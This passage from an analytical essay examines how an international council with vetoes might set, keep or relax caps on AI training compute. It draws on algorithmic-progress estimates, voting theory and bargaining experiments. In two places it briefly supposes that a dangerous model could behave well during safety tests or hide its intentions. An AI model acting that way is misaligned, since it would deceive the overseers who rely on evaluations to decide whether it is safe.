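Even under a cap on computation, developers keep getting more out of each operation by improving the network's design, the data, and the balance between model size and the amount of data. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance falls. If it falls threefold every year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 3⁵, or 243, times as much computation today, about 10²⁶·⁴ FLOP. Finke therefore expects that a limit on computation alone would not pause AI development, even if it were lower than the amounts developers commonly use.

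For a government that cares about what models can do, a fixed cap in effect loosens every year. Suppose the ideal points of 25, 26 and 28 stand for levels of capability, expressed as the computation each would take today, and the council has settled on 25. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the same legal cap allows the equivalent of 26 after about two years and 28 after a little over six. The most cautious member wants to tighten the cap almost from the start, and the middle member agrees after two years. The boldest member refuses, so the cap stays where it is and capability rises a thousandfold on this scale without the council ever approving an increase.

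*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of the yearly gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The newest estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), pools four earlier ones. Its baseline is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Of the four inputs, Tadepalli prefers the falling cost of running a model that achieves a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The other three concern training, and the cost of running models is an imperfect guide to the cost of training them.

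*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how capability rises with training computation, and attributes the rest of the frontier's progress to algorithms. Its central estimate is a sixfold algorithmic gain each year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. With training computation held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier. At those rates, halting the growth of computation would remove only about half of the progress.

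This assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly under a cap as they did while computation was growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt it. They trained small language models with and without certain innovations and found that most saved little computation at any size. The big exception was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which current language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to the computation in use by 2023, they estimate a gain of 2.1-fold a year since 2012, with 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, coming from innovations whose value depends on scale.

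The table compounds these estimates over five years.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Value of a fixed cap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | 2.1-fold | 41 times |
| Tadepalli, baseline | 2.5-fold | 100 times |
| Barnett, low end | 3-fold | 243 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6-fold | 7,800 times |
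| Barnett, high end | 60-fold | 780 million times |

The lowest figure is probably too low for a cap near today's frontier, because developers could still find innovations that improve models of that size. The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these were worth as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, though they also cost more to run.

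History may also be a poor guide in the other direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms help only while computation keeps growing, so capability stagnates under a fixed limit. It adds that researchers facing a lasting limit might instead learn to make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The 243-fold figure is best read as an illustration, since nobody has observed algorithmic progress under a binding cap.

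The stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, which makes cheating quicker. In Gan's model, two countries stop advancing capability altogether, and the follower starts six months behind the leader. The follower would need twelve months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than six after two years of growth in computing capacity. In the nineteenth month, the catch-up time falls below about seven months, and the monitoring needed to deter a breach then costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. These dates come from an illustrative scenario and would change with its assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring, for instance, extends cooperation to nearly the thirty-second month. But the scenario shows how a pause could lose its members' support while its legal default stayed the same.

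### What restrictions on research would change

If governments could also stop algorithmic progress, a persistent cap would come much closer to freezing capability. Even partial success would matter, because the gains compound. If restrictions halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly gain would become a 1.7-fold one. After five years, training at the same cap would be about 16 times as effective, instead of 243 times.

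The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Barnett, who co-wrote it, argues that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if a secret programme recruited them. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might not open classified programmes to inspection. Interviews would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves, and Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report faster research from using AI.

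A much milder restriction might prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI improves AI research without any growth in computing hardware or human staff. In Tadepalli's model, reducing the returns to efficiency research by about 6 per cent would be enough at the baseline estimate. This would do little to keep a cap meaningful, because efficiency would still grow about 2.4-fold a year, and after five years a fixed cap would allow about 74 times as much effective compute.

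The council could instead lower the cap as efficiency improves. Cutting it to a third each year would offset a threefold annual gain in efficiency. If every member has a veto, the treaty would have to build these cuts into the default from the start, because the boldest member could veto each one later. The cuts could not continue forever. Barnett notes that if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limiting computation would probably no longer be a feasible means of control.

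Officials would also have to decide how large the cuts should be, which would depend on the estimate of yearly gain they chose. Serious attempts to measure that gain have produced figures as far apart as 2.1-fold and sixfold. After five years, a cap that offset the sixfold gain would be 190 times lower than one that offset the 2.1-fold gain.

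## Theory: repeated votes, new evidence and small steps

If its members' preferences are fixed, a council with vetoes moves its cap once and then stalls. But a real council would vote many times over several years, and its members might change their minds as they learned more about the safety of large models. They would also know that each decision could affect the next.

### When members change their minds

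The council of three again has ideal points of 25, 26 and 28, and a cap that started at 24. Suppose reassuring evidence about safety raises the most cautious member's ideal point by 0.2 a year, so that its preferred cap grows by about 58 per cent annually. If that member drafted the first proposal, the cap is now 25. A year later the member proposes 25.2, the others agree, and the cap continues to rise by 0.2 a year. If the boldest member drafted the first proposal, the cap is already 26, and it stays there for five years until the cautious member's ideal point reaches 26.

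Either way, the cap then stops at 26, because the middle member still prefers 26 and vetoes anything higher. The cap can rise further only if the evidence persuades that member too. If the middle member's ideal point has also been rising by 0.2 a year, the cautious member still limits increases. In the sixth year the cautious member wants 26.2 and will accept up to 26.4, which is what the boldest member proposes. In the seventh year the cautious member's ideal point is 26.4, the same as the cap, so no increase passes. The cap therefore rises by 0.4, or 2.5-fold, every second year.

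If the cautious member drafted the proposals instead, the cap would rise by 0.2 every year, and the two paths would differ by at most a factor of 1.6, whereas the choice of drafter made a tenfold difference in the first vote. A tenfold increase would take about five years on either path, compared with seventeen months at the growth rate since 2020.

The cap therefore moves in small steps only if members change their minds gradually. If one discovery persuaded both the cautious and the middle member to want a cap of 27, the boldest member could raise it from 26 to 28 in a single vote.

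The boldest member might also refuse small steps to get a large one later. If it blocked every increase until the tenth year, the cautious member would by then want 27 and would accept 28 rather than keep 26. But if the boldest member adds up its distance from 28 in each year, it loses as much by waiting as it gains, so even slight impatience favours the small steps.

After bad news, by contrast, the cap falls only if the boldest member accepts a cut. If the cap is 26 and alarming evidence lowers every member's ideal point by 0.2 a year, the boldest member will veto any cut for ten years. Evidence that alarmed only the cautious member would not change the cap.

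### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

If a decision stays in force until the council changes it, whatever the council adopts today is the reversion point at the next vote. Political economists call this an endogenous status quo. It gives members a reason to vote against a policy they currently like.

Suppose two governments, one cautious and one bold, vote this year and again next year on whether to allow larger training runs. A pause is in force, and both must agree to any change in policy. A number *s* measures how reassuring the evidence is. Each year, scaling up is worth *s* − 1 to the cautious government and *s* + 1 to the bold one, while pausing is worth 0 to both. Both know this year's *s*, and next year's *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 2.

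If this were the only vote, the cautious government would approve whenever *s* was above 1 and the bold one whenever it was above −1. They would disagree only when *s* was between those values.

The second vote changes this. If next year's *s* is 2, both governments will want to scale up, whatever policy is in force. If it is 0, the cautious government will lose 1 from scaling up and the bold one will gain 1, so they will disagree and the existing policy will continue. Approval this year therefore gives the cautious government an even chance of losing 1 next year, an expected loss of 0.5. That government now approves only if *s* is above 1.5. If *s* is 1.2, both governments would gain from scaling up immediately, but the cautious one refuses because it might be unable to stop next year.

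The bold government has the opposite bias. Suppose scaling up is already allowed and *s* is −1.2, so even the bold government would do better this year with a pause. It still vetoes the pause, because it gives up only 0.2 now and keeps a permission worth 0.5 on average next year. Deadlock now occurs when *s* is between −1.5 and 1.5, instead of between −1 and 1.

Further votes widen it again. If each later year's *s* is also equally likely to be 0 or 2, the cautious government's threshold is 1.75 at the first of three votes and 1.875 at the first of four. The threshold rises because an unwanted permission could last through several bad years. If *s* were 1.8 in good years instead of 2, the cautious government would refuse to scale up until only three votes remained, although both governments would benefit from scaling up in every good year.

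Dziuda and Loeper (2011) prove in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* that the effect is general. In their example, conservatives and liberals may both want more public spending in a recession, but the conservatives hold back because they expect the liberals to veto cuts once the economy recovers. In the formal model, two players choose between two policies in every period, and their preferences shift as conditions change. Each player votes for the policy it prefers as the future default unless the other policy offers a large enough immediate gain.

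The bias reinforces itself because players who expect to disagree often care more about the default, so they defend it harder and disagree even more often. When they are patient enough and their preferences are far enough apart, they stop agreeing altogether and policy no longer responds to conditions. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that gridlock can occur even between players with almost identical preferences if they are patient enough.

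A government's bias depends on how its enthusiasm for scaling up compares with the other government's. Even if both expect scaling up to be worthwhile on average, the slightly less enthusiastic one would still lean towards a pause, because the default matters only in years when they disagree, and in those years that government is the one that wants to pause.

In a larger council, the outcome depends on two decisive members, one for each direction of change. Members between them make no difference, so the absorption rule still holds. But giving an outlier a veto prevents more change when votes are repeated than in a single vote. The council has to satisfy a more extreme member, and the decisive members also defend their preferred defaults more strongly because they expect more disagreement.

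Under simple majority rule the bias disappears. The middle member can reverse any decision it regrets, so it votes according to its current preferences. Baron's 1996 model has a legislature that decides by majority and keeps its last programme in force until it passes another. Programmes may expand or contract for a while, but they eventually settle at the level the median legislator prefers. In the earlier council of nine that level would be 26.5, so members who thought ahead could avoid the endless swings that short-sighted ones would cause.

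To favour caution, a treaty might let a majority tighten the cap but require unanimity to loosen it. An example from Dziuda and Loeper suggests that this could instead make members less willing to tighten the cap. Three members choose between two policies, and under simple majority rule the first policy is in force 69 per cent of the time. A new rule then lets a majority abandon that policy but requires unanimity to restore it. If members voted only on their current preferences, the policy would be in force 55 per cent of the time. When they look ahead, it is in force 99.96 per cent of the time, because the middle member will not give up a policy that would be hard to restore.

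If the first policy were scaling up and the second a pause, a rule meant to make pauses easy to introduce would almost eliminate them. The extreme figure depends on the preferences chosen for the example, and members with more similar views would be less biased. Dziuda and Loeper suspect a similar effect in the US Congress, where budget measures that reduce the deficit need a simple majority but those that increase it need 60 per cent of the votes. Politicians who value public spending may resist cutting it in good times because they would struggle to restore it later.

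### Approvals that expire

The council could instead grant approvals for a limited time. Suppose the two governments can allow larger runs for one year, after which the pause returns unless both agree to renew. This year's decision then has no effect on next year's default. The cautious government's threshold falls from 1.5 to 1, the bold one's returns to −1, and runs that would have been blocked at *s* = 1.2 can go ahead. By contrast, when a cap expires, the limit on training disappears.

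Dziuda and Loeper point to existing laws of this kind. Britain's income tax lapses unless Parliament renews it every year, and 24 US states automatically close certain public agencies unless legislators vote to keep them. The usual justification is that regular reviews improve control of the agencies. Dziuda and Loeper add that legislators can agree more easily when a decision does not commit them for the future.

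Members may still disagree about which default to use. If the rules made scaling up the default every year, both governments would again vote according to their current preferences. But when *s* was 0, the cautious government would lose 1 and the bold one would gain 1, whereas a default of pausing would give both 0. Dziuda and Loeper prove that a well-chosen outside default makes the players at least as well off in total, but not that each one gains. The governments might therefore stop arguing about the cap and argue instead about how to draft the expiry clause.

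Expiry has another disadvantage, which doesn't appear in the example because the example has only two policies and leaves the drafter nothing to choose. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) models two parties bargaining over how much to spend on a public good. A party chosen at random makes a proposal, which passes only if the other party agrees. When spending expires every year, the amount depends on which party proposes. When spending continues until the parties change it, the amount either still depends on the proposer or stays at the old level after conditions have changed.

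The council of three would have a similar choice between temporary and lasting approvals. If its approvals lapsed every year and the cap fell back to 24, the members would set it at 25 in years when the most cautious member drafted the proposal and at 26 in other years, so a developer planning a data centre could not know which cap to expect. Lasting approvals would avoid this fluctuation. Bowen and colleagues note that earlier work favoured lasting programmes where economic conditions were stable. However, lasting programmes risk gridlock when preferences change.

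They propose deciding in advance how policy will respond to events. In their model, the first proposer chooses an efficient rule that ties spending to economic conditions. The rule then stays in place because no later proposer can find a replacement that it prefers and the other party will accept. Since 1971, US law has had a rule of this kind, which automatically extends unemployment benefits if certain measures of unemployment rise far enough.

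The two governments could similarly agree to allow larger runs in any year when *s* was above 1. The difficulty would be measuring *s*. Governments broadly accept official unemployment figures, but a council would need a measure of AI safety that both cautious and bold members trusted and that developers could not manipulate. It is not clear that any current test meets this standard. If the members had to vote each year on what the evidence meant, they would again be bargaining over the cap.

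### Learning from a trial step

The analysis so far assumes that evidence arrives regardless of what the council does. But some evidence may come only from training a larger model. A council that refused every increase would then never see evidence that might change its members' minds.

Uncertainty about who will benefit can block a step even if most members would gain from it. Dziuda and Loeper cite 1991 work by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on how such uncertainty preserves the status quo. Suppose five states decide by majority whether to allow a larger run. Two know they would gain 1. Of the other three, one would gain 1 and two would lose 1, but none of them knows whether it would gain or lose. Each of the three has an expected loss of 1/3, so all three vote no and the run is blocked, although three of the five states would have gained.

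A trial would reveal the winners, who could then vote to continue. If every state had a veto, however, the result would depend on whether the approval expired. If it did, either loser could refuse to renew it. If it didn't, any winner could stop the others from ending the trial. States that were unsure would have even more reason to refuse to begin.

According to Anesi and Bowen's *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution and Voting Rules* (2018), Bruno Strulovici found in a 2010 study of long trials that voting could not sustain an efficient amount of experimentation when voters learned during the trial whether they personally benefited. In Anesi and Bowen's model, members already know how much they would gain from a successful reform, but not whether it works. Only a good reform produces successes, which come at random times, so each period without one lowers everyone's confidence. Members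 with less to gain want to stop sooner.

If each member has a veto and members cannot compensate each other, the member that would stop first decides whether the trial begins. Once it begins, it continues until everyone agrees to stop, so the member that would stop last decides when it ends. A cautious government might therefore support a short trial but refuse to start one that a bolder government could prolong.

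Anesi and Bowen illustrate the problem with a committee of five that needs four votes to change policy. All five think the reform has a two-thirds chance of being good. Three of them get a payoff of 1 per period from the safe alternative and want a trial that ends when their confidence falls to 60 per cent. The other two get almost nothing from the safe alternative, so they would continue the trial almost indefinitely, and their two votes are enough to block the others from stopping it. An endless trial is worth only about 0.89 per period to the first three, so they refuse to start one, even though all five would have gained from a short trial.

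An approval that expired after each period would solve this problem. The three cautious members could end the trial when they chose, so they would have no reason to block it at the start. Compensation could also help, much as benefit-sharing did when the council linked it to the cap. Anesi and Bowen show that without vetoes, even a small amount of redistribution makes an efficient trial possible, though not certain. A majority can share the proceeds among its members and exclude anyone who breaks the bargain, but it cannot exclude a veto holder, so it must pay that member enough to accept both the start and the end of the trial. The published article, *Policy Experimentation in Committees* (Anesi and Bowen 2021), concludes that veto rights are a greater obstacle to good experimentation than limits on redistribution.

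A single success in Anesi and Bowen's model also proves that the reform is good, whereas a larger AI training run without an accident would probably prove much less. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that larger models are dangerous, and expects each test to reveal the danger half the time if it exists. After one trial that reveals no danger, its estimate falls to 11 per cent, and after a second, independent one it falls to 6 per cent. A series of trials could therefore gradually raise a cautious member's ideal point. The estimate would fall more slowly if a dangerous model could behave well during tests.

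### When a step cannot be undone

The committee that Anesi and Bowen study can always return to the safe alternative. An AI council could order a developer to stop a training run or delete a model, but it could not recover stolen or published copies or make researchers forget what they had learned. If the model caused a catastrophe, a vote to restore the pause would come too late.

In the example with two governments, suppose next year's *s* will be either 2 or −2. Both governments will want to scale up if it is 2 and pause if it is −2, so it does not matter which policy is the default. This year's thresholds are therefore the same as in a single vote, 1 for the cautious government and −1 for the bold one, even if approvals last until both governments revoke them.

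If scaling up cannot be reversed, bad evidence will leave the cautious government with a loss of 3 and the bold one with a loss of 1. The chance of bad evidence is one half, so the cautious government now approves only if *s* is above 2.5. The bold government's threshold also rises, from −1 to −0.5. Irreversibility therefore makes both governments more reluctant to start, whereas lasting approvals made the cautious one more reluctant to start and the bold one more reluctant to stop.

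Expiry dates do not help with this part of the problem, because they let the council refuse further runs but the model it has already approved still exists. Stronger security might help, because a model that stays inside one well-guarded data centre is easier to delete. A cautious government might therefore reasonably approve a run under those conditions but reject it if the developer planned to publish the model.

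The case for a trial also depends on what governments could learn without one. If experiments on existing models would answer the same safety questions, the council could wait for the results and take no new risk. If the dangerous behaviour appears only in larger models, those experiments would not reveal it, but the trial might create the danger it was meant to investigate. Small steps reduce this risk only if warning signs appear before serious harm becomes possible.

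### Whether vetoes lead to better proposals

A government that wanted a larger run could try to win over a cautious member by offering stronger safeguards. Vetoes could improve safety as well as delay scale-up if they encouraged governments to make such offers.

Hirsch and Shotts (2023) analyse a general version of this bargain in *Veto Players and Policy Development*. Each policy has a political position and a level of quality. Members disagree about the position, but all value quality, such as lower costs or competent administration. The proposer must commit the resources for quality in advance and cannot transfer that quality to a policy with a different position. For a training cap, the nearest equivalent might be safety work on a particular run, including tests, secure storage and outside inspection.

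A member's payoff in the model is the policy's quality minus the square of its distance from the member's ideal point. Suppose the current cap is 25.5, the middle member wants 26, and a bold proposer wants 28 and loses 3 in effort for each unit of quality it adds. If the middle member can decide alone, it can set the cap at 26, so the proposer must offer it something at least as good. If a cautious member has a veto, the proposer must leave that member no worse off than under the current cap. At this rate of effort, the proposer's best cap is a third of the way from the ideal point of the member it must satisfy to its own. It makes no proposal if that would mean lowering the cap.

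| Cautious member with a veto | New cap | Quality supplied | Middle member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.67 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Ideal point 25 | 26 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ideal point 24.5 | 25.67 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Ideal point 24 | Stays at 25.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

When the veto holder is at 25, the proposer offers a lower cap and more safety work, and the middle member benefits from both. At 24.5, the proposer settles for a smaller increase and does less safety work. At 24, the veto holder is so hard to satisfy that the proposer does not try. If quality corresponds to safety work, a veto holder's caution increases safety work when it is moderate but prevents it when it is extreme.

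Hirsch and Shotts also consider proposers on both sides. When the veto players are moderate, both sides develop policies. As the veto players become more extreme, the side that likes the status quo stops doing so, and eventually the other side does too. The middle member gains when a fairly extreme veto player forces a dissatisfied proposer to work harder. The middle member loses when the veto players are very moderate, because they reduce useful competition without forcing a proposer to work harder. An earlier version, *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts 2015), adds that a veto can help only if its holder is on the opposite side from a potential proposer.

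This suggests that governments and companies that favour scaling up would supply most of the safety work supporting proposals for a higher cap. Governments that were happy with the pause would have less reason to fund that work.

The model is an imperfect match for safety work because it assumes that everyone can see a policy's quality. A company might invest in tests that impressed the council and neglect risks that inspectors could not measure. The model also assumes that quality benefits only the policy it was developed for, but much safety research would be useful to competitors, so a company might leave it to others. Such research might have wider benefits, but the model does not show that vetoes would produce more of it.

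### Whether a long pause could end

Some opponents of a pause argue that it could last much longer than governments intended. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a larger jump in capability when it ended. Governments would foresee this and might extend the pause or relax it very slowly. Requiring proof of safety could also prolong the pause, particularly if researchers could not rule out that a model was hiding its intentions.

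A temporary ban may be lifted, or it may lead to a permanent end to the activity. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary moratorium of 1974 on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later phased out nuclear power altogether. However, neither case involved a growing stock of equipment that would make the end of the ban more abrupt.

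The argument is strongest if the council can only keep the pause or abolish it. Suppose the cap is 26 and the most cautious member's ideal point starts at 26 and rises by 0.2 a year, while the other members always want higher caps. If computing capacity grows as fast as in Gan's scenario, the largest run possible without a cap rises by 0.6 a year. After five years, the cautious member wants 27 and would tolerate up to 28, which is as far from its ideal point as the current cap, but abolition would lead to 29. The same is true at every other vote, so it always votes to keep the pause, although it would like to allow larger runs. Its ideal point would have to rise by more than 0.3 a year before it would accept abolition.

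This obstacle disappears if the council can raise the cap by any amount. The cap could move to 26.2 after one year and reach 27 after five without permitting the jump that the cautious member fears. The member might still hesitate if each increase were permanent, because later evidence could be worse and a bolder government could veto a cut. Letting each increase expire, so that the cap returned to its previous level, would reduce this concern unless the larger models had already caused irreversible harm.

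Graded caps do not remove all the pressure. After five years, the cap of 27 in this example would still be a hundredth of the largest run developers could make, so a country would have more to gain by leaving the agreement than it had at the start. Opponents of a pause could still argue that it would end slowly, or that it would break down before the council had finished relaxing it.

Supporters of a very long halt would not mind if the pause ended slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has called for an indefinite and worldwide moratorium on large training runs. A government with this view and a veto would reject an increase to 26.2 as firmly as it rejected abolition, and breaking the change into smaller steps would make no difference. The pause would last because a veto holder wanted it to. If a government rejected abolition but accepted 26.2, the size of the jump would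 be a better explanation.

Other supporters of a pause reply that even a temporary one could be worthwhile. Governments could allow particular kinds of system once researchers had shown how to control them, without waiting for proof that every larger model was safe. Some also argue that governments need to have the means to stop development in place before an emergency, because there might not be time to create them once it had begun. This supports setting up a council early, but it does not settle whether every member should have a veto over raising the cap.

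## Laboratory experiments with veto committees

Researchers can't observe a government's preferences directly, but in a laboratory they can set participants' preferences and the default by deciding what each person earns from every outcome. If the group fails to agree, the researchers know whether an agreement was possible.

Participants earn money that depends on their decisions, and the instructions usually avoid political labels. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of this work, argues that if a theory fails in such a simple setting, its usefulness in more complex ones is in serious doubt. Success in the laboratory is weaker evidence, because governments face pressures that the experiments leave out.

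Most of the experiments use a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, in which a group divides a sum of money. A computer picks one member at random to propose a division, and everyone votes. The game ends when a proposal passes. Each time one fails, the sum shrinks and the computer picks a proposer again.

### Delay when everyone must agree

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, used this game to compare unanimity with majority rule. Their subjects were 48 Oxford students in groups of three, half under each rule. Each group had £20 to divide and lost 10 per cent of it whenever a proposal failed. The students played 15 games for money in newly drawn groups and received payment for one, chosen at random. They received £10.30 on average.

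The theory predicts no delay under either rule. If the first proposal failed, £18 would remain, and each member could expect a third of it, or £6. An offer of £6 should therefore be just enough to buy a vote. The proposer would give £6 to one member and keep £14 under majority rule, or give £6 to each of the other two and keep £8 under unanimity.

Under majority rule, 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. Some difference is expected because unanimity requires more votes. If each of the two members besides the proposer had an independent 85 per cent chance of accepting, at least one would accept 98 per cent of the time, but both would accept only 72 per cent of the time. Miller and Vanberg add that their statistical test may overstate the certainty of the difference because the same people voted repeatedly.

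Individuals also bargained harder when they had a veto. They rejected 64 per cent of offers at the predicted level of £6 under unanimity, compared with 48 per cent under majority rule. These rejections only just contradict the theory, because a member loses nothing by refusing an offer at that level. Members accepted about 90 per cent of better offers under both rules. According to the survey, another experiment, by Fréchette and Vespa, found that about 90 per cent of votes were consistent with accepting any offer worth at least as much as continuing to bargain.

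Miller and Vanberg suggest that fear of exclusion makes people more accommodating under majority rule. In the last ten games, 78 per cent of majority-rule proposals gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, a member could refuse without that risk, but gained little by doing so. In the 22 cases where the researchers could follow someone who had rejected a proposal that then failed, the average offer rose from 28 to 32 per cent. If the second figure is a share of the remaining £18, the offer rose from £5.60 to £5.76, while the group lost £2.

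Unanimity did produce fairer proposals, almost all of which gave each member at least 30 per cent of the money. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had described this trade-off in 1962, arguing that a stricter voting rule protects people from harmful decisions but makes decisions harder to reach. *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) found that groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when reaching a decision was expensive and a bad decision did little harm. The same reasoning might favour a strict rule for a council worried about catastrophe, since a bad decision could do enormous harm.

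A larger council would probably be slower still. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg 2014), proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. This is consistent with the absorption rule, under which adding a member with a middling position does not change which agreements are possible, because the experiment measured how long people took to reach an agreement. Each participant also wanted a larger share for themselves, so none had a middling position.

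### One member with a veto

The theory makes a sharper prediction when only one member has a veto. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, compared three-member committees with and without a veto player. Proposals needed a majority, which in the veto committees had to include the veto player. After a failed vote, the money available shrank by 50 per cent in "urgent" committees and by 5 per cent in "non-urgent" ones (Sung 2007, *Dissertation abstract*).

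Under the standard model, if all three members are equally likely to propose, the veto player in the urgent committee should receive 43 per cent of the money on average, and a proposer without a veto should have to offer the veto player 21 per cent. In the non-urgent committee, those figures rise to 84 and 80 per cent, because a veto is worth more when its holder loses less by waiting.

Veto players who made the proposal obtained considerably more than other proposers, though less than the theory predicts. Members without a veto were more willing to compromise, and they accepted lower shares when delay was expensive. In another version, the experimenters separated the power to propose from the power to block and found that blocking mattered more.

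Contrary to the theory, committees with a veto player took longer to agree, especially when delay cost little. This was mostly because members without a veto could not get their own proposals passed at the first attempt. They may have offered too little. The theory predicts that in a non-urgent committee such a member would have to propose giving away four-fifths of the money, which few people are likely to do readily.

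The experiment supports the general idea that patience strengthens a veto, but its subjects all lost money at the same rate. In an AI council, how much members lose from delay would depend on the default and would differ between cautious and bold members.

### When each decision becomes the next default

In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) tested a committee that meets repeatedly and keeps its last decision until it adopts another. The subjects were 96 students at the University of California, San Diego, in groups of three with one permanent veto player. Each round they divided 60 tokens, worth $2 in total. A change needed the votes of the veto player and at least one other member. After every round, the experimenter rolled a die to decide whether the game would continue. The chance of continuing was three-quarters in half of the sessions and one-half in the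 others, so future rounds mattered more in the former.

In the equilibrium that Nunnari derives, the veto player gradually takes almost everything by alternating which of the other two members it gives tokens to in return for support. Suppose the veto player and one other member have 30 tokens each, and the third has none. If the game is likely to last longer, the veto player can propose 45 tokens for itself and 15 for the third member, who will accept. The next time it can make a proposal, it can offer about 7 tokens to the member who now has none and keep the rest. That member holds out for more than a single token because enriching the veto player weakens everyone else's position in later rounds. If the game is likely to end sooner, members accept less, and the veto player can go from 30 tokens to about 52 in one step.

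The students behaved much like this. Veto players' shares rose over time, and faster when the future mattered less. When their proposals were accepted, veto players gained an average of 8 tokens if the future mattered more and 13 if it mattered less. They took tokens from the richer of the other two members and gave some to the poorer one. Once they held at least two-thirds of the money, they almost never lost it.

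| Division in force | Survived the next round, future matters more | Survived the next round, future matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Veto player has at least two-thirds | 98% | 97% |
| All three have substantial shares | 80% | 55% |
| Mainly the two members without a veto | 67% | 29% |
| Mainly the veto player and one other | 51–56% | 42–43% |

The second and third rows contradict the prediction. In Nunnari's equilibrium the committee abandons both kinds of division immediately, but in the experiment policies lasted longer. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, a theoretical paper, offers one possible explanation, which is that patient members without a veto protect each other from losing their shares. Some students may also have thought an even division was fair.

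The veto player's steady gains would not occur in a council where every state has a veto. If all three students had held vetoes, no division of the 60 tokens could have changed, because giving one student more means giving another less. But changing a training cap can sometimes benefit every member of the council. Nunnari calls bargaining over a single policy scale an important direction for further work.

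Nunnari's result is more relevant to a council in which one powerful state has a veto and the others decide by majority. That state might buy off different partners in turn until it had the policy it wanted. In his theory, it cannot do this if only the other members may make proposals. The experiment did not test that rule, since every member had an equal chance to propose.

### Talking before the vote

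Unlike diplomats, the students in Miller and Vanberg's experiment could not talk to each other. The survey describes two experiments by Agranov and Tergiman that let members message each other freely before each proposal. Under majority rule, members wrote privately to the proposer and undercut each other for a place in the winning coalition, which left the proposer with more money. Under unanimity, most messages were public and concerned fairness. Divisions became more equal, and there was much less delay.

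This is encouraging for a council with vetoes, but students who are equal in every respect can easily agree that equal shares are fair. States with very different stocks of chips and different views of the danger might disagree about what cap is fair. Diplomats also have to defend any concession at home, whereas the students bargained only for themselves.

Talking helped less when it risked ending the negotiation. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg 2020), every second of discussion increased the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. If that happened, each player received a fixed amount, and these amounts added up to less than the sum being divided. Groups talked for longer under unanimity, and their negotiations broke down more often, particularly when the fixed amounts were unequal.

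Unequal fallbacks make unanimous agreement harder. Suppose three people can share £20, but if they fail to agree, one receives £9 and the others £2 each. The first person will refuse an equal split, which gives everyone £6.67. If each person instead receives their fallback plus a third of the remaining £7, the first person gets £11.33 and the others £4.33 each. Each method looks fair to someone, but under unanimity all three have to accept the same one. A government that expected to do well after a cap lapsed would be in the first person's position.

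The voting rule also determines whether a player benefits from a good fallback, meaning its payoff if no agreement is reached. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, show that under unanimity a player's expected payoff always rises with its fallback. It may not under less demanding rules, presumably because the others can leave out a member who would demand more for its vote. The unanimity result agrees with Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which a worse default makes a voter accept more proposals.

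People may also value a veto for its own sake. *Why do People Veto?* (2000) reports an experiment that began by measuring how much money people would accept in place of vetoes of three strengths. They cared about having a veto but not about how strong it was, although proposers feared the stronger ones. If governments felt the same way, they might accept a weaker veto more readily than losing it altogether.

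### Choosing a policy, and the value of waiting

Deciding on a cap is more like choosing a point on a line than dividing cash. The survey describes an experiment of this kind by Christiansen and colleagues, in which three members with different ideal policies decided by majority. Some groups could also divide a sum of money among their members. First proposals passed much more often in those groups, and members were generally better off in total. But the money also moved the policy, on average, towards one of the extreme members, as the theory had predicted. Side payments might therefore help a deadlocked council agree, but on a different cap from the one its middle member prefers. The experiment had no vetoes, so it cannot show how much a blocking member would demand.

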